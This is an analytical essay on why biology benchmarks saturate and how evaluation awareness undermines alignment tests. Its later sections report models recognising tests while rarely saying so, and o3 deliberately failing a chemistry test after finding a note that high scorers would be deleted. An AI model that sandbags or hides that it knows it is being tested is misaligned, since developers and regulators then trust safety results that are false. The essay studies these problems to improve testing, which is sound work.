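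Akhtar and colleagues' findings on what keeps a benchmark useful give Ivanov and Volkov's approach little support. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but those that ask for open-ended answers did no better than those with a fixed list of answers. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to prioritize real difficulty and larger question sets over surface variety. But they didn't test pairing or extra wrong options, so this evidence is indirect.

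Two of the three benchmarks in the 2025 paper have since come close to their limits. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* listed WMDP-bio among the benchmarks showing signs of saturation. The best models had scored 40–70% on GPQA. Accuracy reached 93% in 2025, compared with 81.2% for experts, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of hacking skill.

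The most useful recent evidence on biology is *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 study from RAND, an American research institute. The study used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same set of answers. The method can identify the questions that still separate strong models. The study found that many tasks no longer provide any information, but that a set of difficult ones still does, and that models' recent gains are concentrated in those.

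This suggests that a better way to revive an old benchmark is to drop the questions that all models get right and report results on the rest, instead of making every question more awkward. That takes little work and leaves the subject matter of the questions unchanged. The remaining set may be small, though, which would make the scores noisy. The link to danger is also unproven, since Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks as theorized to be relevant to real-world risks.

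Models have not yet mastered some biology tests. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves room to measure further progress. But the model outscored every expert who took the test, so the test can no longer support the claim that the best models know less than specialists.

That is a more pressing problem than the loss of rankings. Low scores can help rule out a danger, but only while models still get them. Each test that models master leaves one fewer for developers who depend on such results to make release decisions. Asking the same questions in a harder format cannot make the test useful for this purpose again, because the models still know the answers. The RAND findings suggest that biology still has informative tasks, but if recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones, those will eventually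 stop being informative.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests setting tasks that people don't know how to do. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, a set of problems in analysing biological data, has 23 questions that none of its experts could answer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 29.6% on them and 82.6% on the questions that at least one expert had solved. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 5.2% on the hard questions, so they still separate models. But Anthropic doesn't know whether all 23 can be solved, so a low score on them is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill.

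## When can developers and governments rely on test results?

A model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in the respect the test covers, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. For example, a model that can't find the mistake that would make a written protocol fail is unlikely to guide a beginner past it, but a model that does find it may still not be useful in the lab. Testers can use a harder test, such as having the model mentor the beginner, but a pass would still leave it uncertain whether the model is dangerous.

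Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 models could really help someone make a weapon. Of those 20, 19 pass the test, and so do 40 of the 80 harmless models. Then 40 of the 41 models that fail are harmless, but only 19 of the 59 that pass could help make a weapon.

| | Dangerous models among those that fail | Dangerous models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every model does its best | 1 of 41 (2%) | 19 of 59 (32%) |
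| Every model passes | no model fails | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| 8 of the dangerous models fail on purpose | 9 of 49 (18%) | 11 of 51 (22%) |

In the first row, a fail cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 2%, while a pass raises it only to 32%. Once a test is saturated, models no longer fail it, so it can't give the reassuring result. Several older biology tests have nearly reached that point. Sandbagging is worse in one way, because developers still get reassuring results and have no obvious reason to distrust them.

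A fail also means little if the testers didn't try hard to get the model to succeed. In LAB-Bench, the human participants could use tools and the models could not, so a web search might have turned some failures into passes. Google's Project Zero raised the score on one kind of hacking task from 2% to 71% by using a newer model and giving it better tools. The newer model accounts for some of that jump, but nobody could have told from the original 2% how much the score could improve.

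### The scheming study and its critics

Ivanov's May 2025 study tested whether models recognise tests, which usually comes before sandbagging, but it used alignment evaluations and no biology. Ivanov and dan_moken took scenarios from the part of Apollo's benchmark that checks whether a model will disable the oversight it works under, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet how likely each one was to be a test. Claude put the probability at 0.9–0.98, and automated rewriting based on its own explanations did not lower it. A combination of further edits lowered it to 0.80–0.90. More rounds of rewriting lowered it to about 0.75–0.8, but by then the scenarios had changed too much to work as tests. Claude mostly answered 0.1–0.35 for real prompts written for AI agents.

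The post concludes that tests which don't convince the model that they are real may "measure something else". Most likely, they measure how a model behaves when it thinks someone is watching. But Claude only rated the scenarios in this study and did not act in them, so the ratings can't show whether recognising a test would have changed its behaviour.

One of the two main objections from commenters under *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* was that asking a model whether it is in a test reveals the answer, since hardly anyone except testers asks this. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues share this worry in *Probing and Steering LLM Evaluation Awareness*, where they say direct questioning "adds unwanted signals".

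The low ratings for real prompts partly answer this, because Claude got the same question about those. A later comment suggested that the question moves the model to roughly even odds, and that details of the prompt then move the rating up or down. If so, a rating of 0.95 means that Claude considers those details 19 times as likely to appear in a test as in real use. If only one conversation in 1,000 were a test, the same details would justify a probability of about 2%. The high ratings are therefore poor evidence of what Claude would think if nobody asked. The gap between the ratings for test scenarios and real prompts is better evidence, although another comment pointed out that many real prompts are easy to identify because they would be useless as tests.

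Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness without asking the model whether it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* did this on Llama 3.3 70B using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes classified existing deception tests as test-like. This supports Ivanov's finding on a different model, though the probes may be detecting the artificial style of a prompt rather than anything like a belief that it is a test.

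In a later comment on his own work, Ivanov defended direct questioning. He said that research comparing several methods had found that his measured much the same thing as a reader's proposed alternative, but with more sensitivity. He trusts the models' explanations less. He has informally observed that a model asked twice why a prompt looks like a test may give completely different reasons each time.

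The second objection was that self-reported probabilities may not move evenly as a scenario becomes more realistic. The commenter had worked on the problem for a bounty programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute, but had tried only a couple of environments. In this person's experience, recent Claude models gave 0.7–0.9 to any environment they found unrealistic and 0.1–0.3 once it became realistic enough. A fall from 0.95 to 0.83 could then mean that the scenario was close to the point where the probability drops sharply, which would make the edits more successful than they looked. Someone replying on the study's behalf agreed that Claude's opinion need not change linearly and called the study work in progress.

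In another exchange, which may matter more, a commenter wondered whether models treat any serious moral dilemma as a test. The reply was that this fitted the results, because when rewrites could remove a scenario's central conflict, Claude stopped calling it a test. This is a problem for test designers, who need the conflict. But if a model also mistakes real dilemmas for tests, it may behave the same way in both, and the test results would then be informative. Ivanov later made a similar point, writing that he doesn't much mind if models suspect a test during ordinary use, as long as they can't tell tests from ordinary use.

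### Is more realism enough?

*Calibrating alignment evals* summarises the evidence behind Ivanov's "dead end" post of January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in over 80% of transcripts and almost never misbehaved, but misbehaviour returned when researchers removed this awareness. When Ivanov fixed the features that gave a test away, models recognised the test for other reasons.

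Ivanov also called for changes in training, in a post that LessWrong's *AI Evaluations* page dates to 29 January. Anthropic had already tried one by then. According to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, it removed parts of its training that had accidentally encouraged models to reason about being tested. Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, though less often than Haiku 4.5.

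Apollo had a similar experience. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a short training run meant to reduce scheming. His team filtered out examples that mentioned being evaluated, but the model still mentioned it more often as training went on. He expects this to happen by default to anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning. Both cases support Ivanov's view that training is part of the cause. They also suggest that fixing the training will be harder than removing such examples.

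Measures to stop models recognising tests may remove only the visible signs that they do. O'Brien's 2026 policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Ivanov reported the same pattern with Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. Petri's measures against evaluation awareness worked well judging by what models wrote, but when he questioned the models about the transcripts, they still recognised a test.

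The May 2025 post predicted that the problem would get worse with future models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues offer some support in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They used probes on 15 open models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the internal distinction between tests and real use followed a power law in model size. These models are small by current standards, and a clearer internal distinction doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves.

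Ivanov himself provides some of the best evidence against worrying too much. He wrote that he had built a highly realistic alignment benchmark and then made it less realistic, and the models' behaviour did not change. He added that another paper had reported a change in a similar experiment. His comment gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how strong his own evidence is. For instance, if the models almost never misbehaved on the realistic version, they could hardly have behaved better on the less realistic one.

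Kissane and colleagues at Anthropic made coding audits more realistic. The share of comparisons in which a judge model mistook an audit for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the behaviour of the model under test did not change significantly. If the audits had been indistinguishable from real use, the judge would have been wrong about half the time, so the improved versions may still have looked like tests.

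However, OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and the blackmail experiment that Ivanov cites also suggests that such awareness affects behaviour. These findings can all be true. *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* separates three claims that people often confuse: that a model can recognise a test, that it behaves differently in different contexts, and that it behaves differently because it recognised the test. Ivanov's 2025 study supports only the first claim. In his later benchmark, recognition, if it occurred, made no visible difference to behaviour. Developers will have to check for each test whether recognition changes behaviour, which they can do by running a more and a less realistic version and comparing the results.

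Ivanov has kept building tests of his own, including alignment tests that, he says, models could not distinguish from production data.

### How much of this applies to capability tests?

Recognising a biology test doesn't give a model the answers, so it can make the model's score misleadingly low but not misleadingly high. This is a problem only when the model has a reason to score low and can do so without being detected.

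High scores can also mislead because, as NIST, the US standards institute, warns, models sometimes complete agent tasks in ways the evaluator did not intend. A model that finds the answer online, for example, may get credit for the skill being tested without having it. In a dangerous-capability test, this mistake overstates the danger, which is at least safer than understating it.

There is evidence that models can sandbag. O'Brien describes a chemistry test by OpenAI and Apollo in which o3 found a note saying that developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. The experiment shows that sandbagging is possible, but because the researchers planted both the threat and the note, it can't show how often a model would sandbag on an ordinary biology test. Ivanov drew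 attention to a less artificial example, GPT-5's refusals on METR's tasks, but a refusal is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer.

Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for*, argue that test designers have to allow for models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically, and that game theory can help. In the chemistry example, a designer could run the same questions with and without the threat. If the score rises when the threat is removed, ignorance did not cause the low score. This comparison would miss a model that assumes a high score has bad consequences even without the threat. To detect such a model, testers could train a copy of it on similar questions with known answers. A sudden jump in score after very little training would suggest that the model already had the knowledge.

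No such remedy exists for alignment evaluations, because training a model to behave well in a test changes what the test is meant to measure. So Ivanov's findings don't justify distrusting biology scores as much as scheming scores. His 2025 study doesn't show that any model scored below its actual ability on BioLP-bench or WMDP.

Capability benchmarks do matter indirectly. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) sketches a rule for deciding whether to train a larger model. The developer first asks whether the next model might be able to cause a catastrophe if it tried. If not, training can go ahead. If so, the developer needs alignment evaluations good enough to give confidence that the model wouldn't try. Under such a rule, as models master more capability tests, developers have to rely more on alignment evaluations, which suffer most when a model recognises that it is being tested.

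### Who acts on a bad result?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that tie release and safeguards to risk thresholds, and they use tests to help judge whether a model has crossed one. Ivanov and his co-author wrote that developers use Apollo's scheming benchmark, but they didn't name any developer that uses it or any decision based on it. If developers do rely on it, its flaws would probably lead one of them to give a model access to sensitive systems because the model behaved well in scenarios it had recognised as tests.

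Developers have commercial reasons to want tests that work. The Information reported that evaluation awareness could undermine their ability to show off scores to potential clients, and quoted an employee of the coding start-up Cognition on how important evaluations are for convincing customers. That interest is strongest when a high score helps to sell the model. On a dangerous-capability test, a low score is more convenient, so a developer who gets one has less reason to check whether it is accurate.

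In a discussion of *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, a commenter suggested that people are drawn to evaluations because they see them as "completely cooperative and non-adversarial", unlike regulation and advocacy. Ivanov quoted this and added, "Unless the eval results require action that AI developers won't like". This remark about incentives was his only comment in the thread, and he didn't say which actions he thinks a result should require or who should enforce them.

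In the post itself, Ivanov went much further, arguing that outside evaluators can achieve little without laws that force developers to act on their findings, and that they depend on the developers for access to models. He knew of no model that an external evaluation had blocked, delayed or constrained, and claimed that insiders fear losing access if they criticise the companies. One reply was that regulations do exist, including the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. Another was that lawmakers will find it easier to require testing if competent testers are already at work. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that a developer would have to change its plans after a bad result, which was Ivanov's concern.

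It also helps to decide before testing what counts as a bad result. In an early study of biological risk, OpenAI treated expert marks of at least 8 out of 10 on written tasks as a sign of increased concern, but admitted that the number was fairly arbitrary. A developer that has not committed to a threshold can ask for a harder test each time a model passes, and it will always have a reasonable argument for doing so, because passing a test never proves that a model is dangerous.

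The asymmetry applies to Anthropic's judgement in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher CB-2 threshold. If Anthropic is wrong about CB-1, it has taken unnecessary precautions, but if it is wrong about CB-2, a model is in use with weaker precautions than it should have. Saturation and sandbagging also threaten the CB-2 conclusion rather than the CB-1 conclusion, in so far as it rests on things the model failed to do, so the evidence for it needs close examination. Ivanov's 2025 study is not evidence that the judgement was wrong, because it concerned a much older model and did not cover biology.

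O'Brien proposes three policies that would make such judgements easier to check. The first is to keep models' written reasoning readable, with minimum standards and a way to verify that developers meet them. Researchers caught o3 failing on purpose because they could read its reasoning. But the Opus 4.6 figures suggest that a model can recognise far more tests than it mentions, so readable reasoning won't be enough.

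O'Brien's second proposal would help with that. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop standards for giving outside evaluators more time and deeper access, including to models' internal activity, information about training data and developers' own test results. Congress would consider requiring secure access and funding the evaluators. With this access, evaluators could use probes or try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, instead of relying on its answers. The proposal would also make evaluators less dependent on a developer's goodwill, the weakness that Ivanov's remark points to, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to act on their findings.

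The third proposal is stronger monitoring and control after release, which would limit the harm from a model that had misled its testers. O'Brien acknowledges that the methods are immature. A recent NIST report found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few validated ways of doing it.
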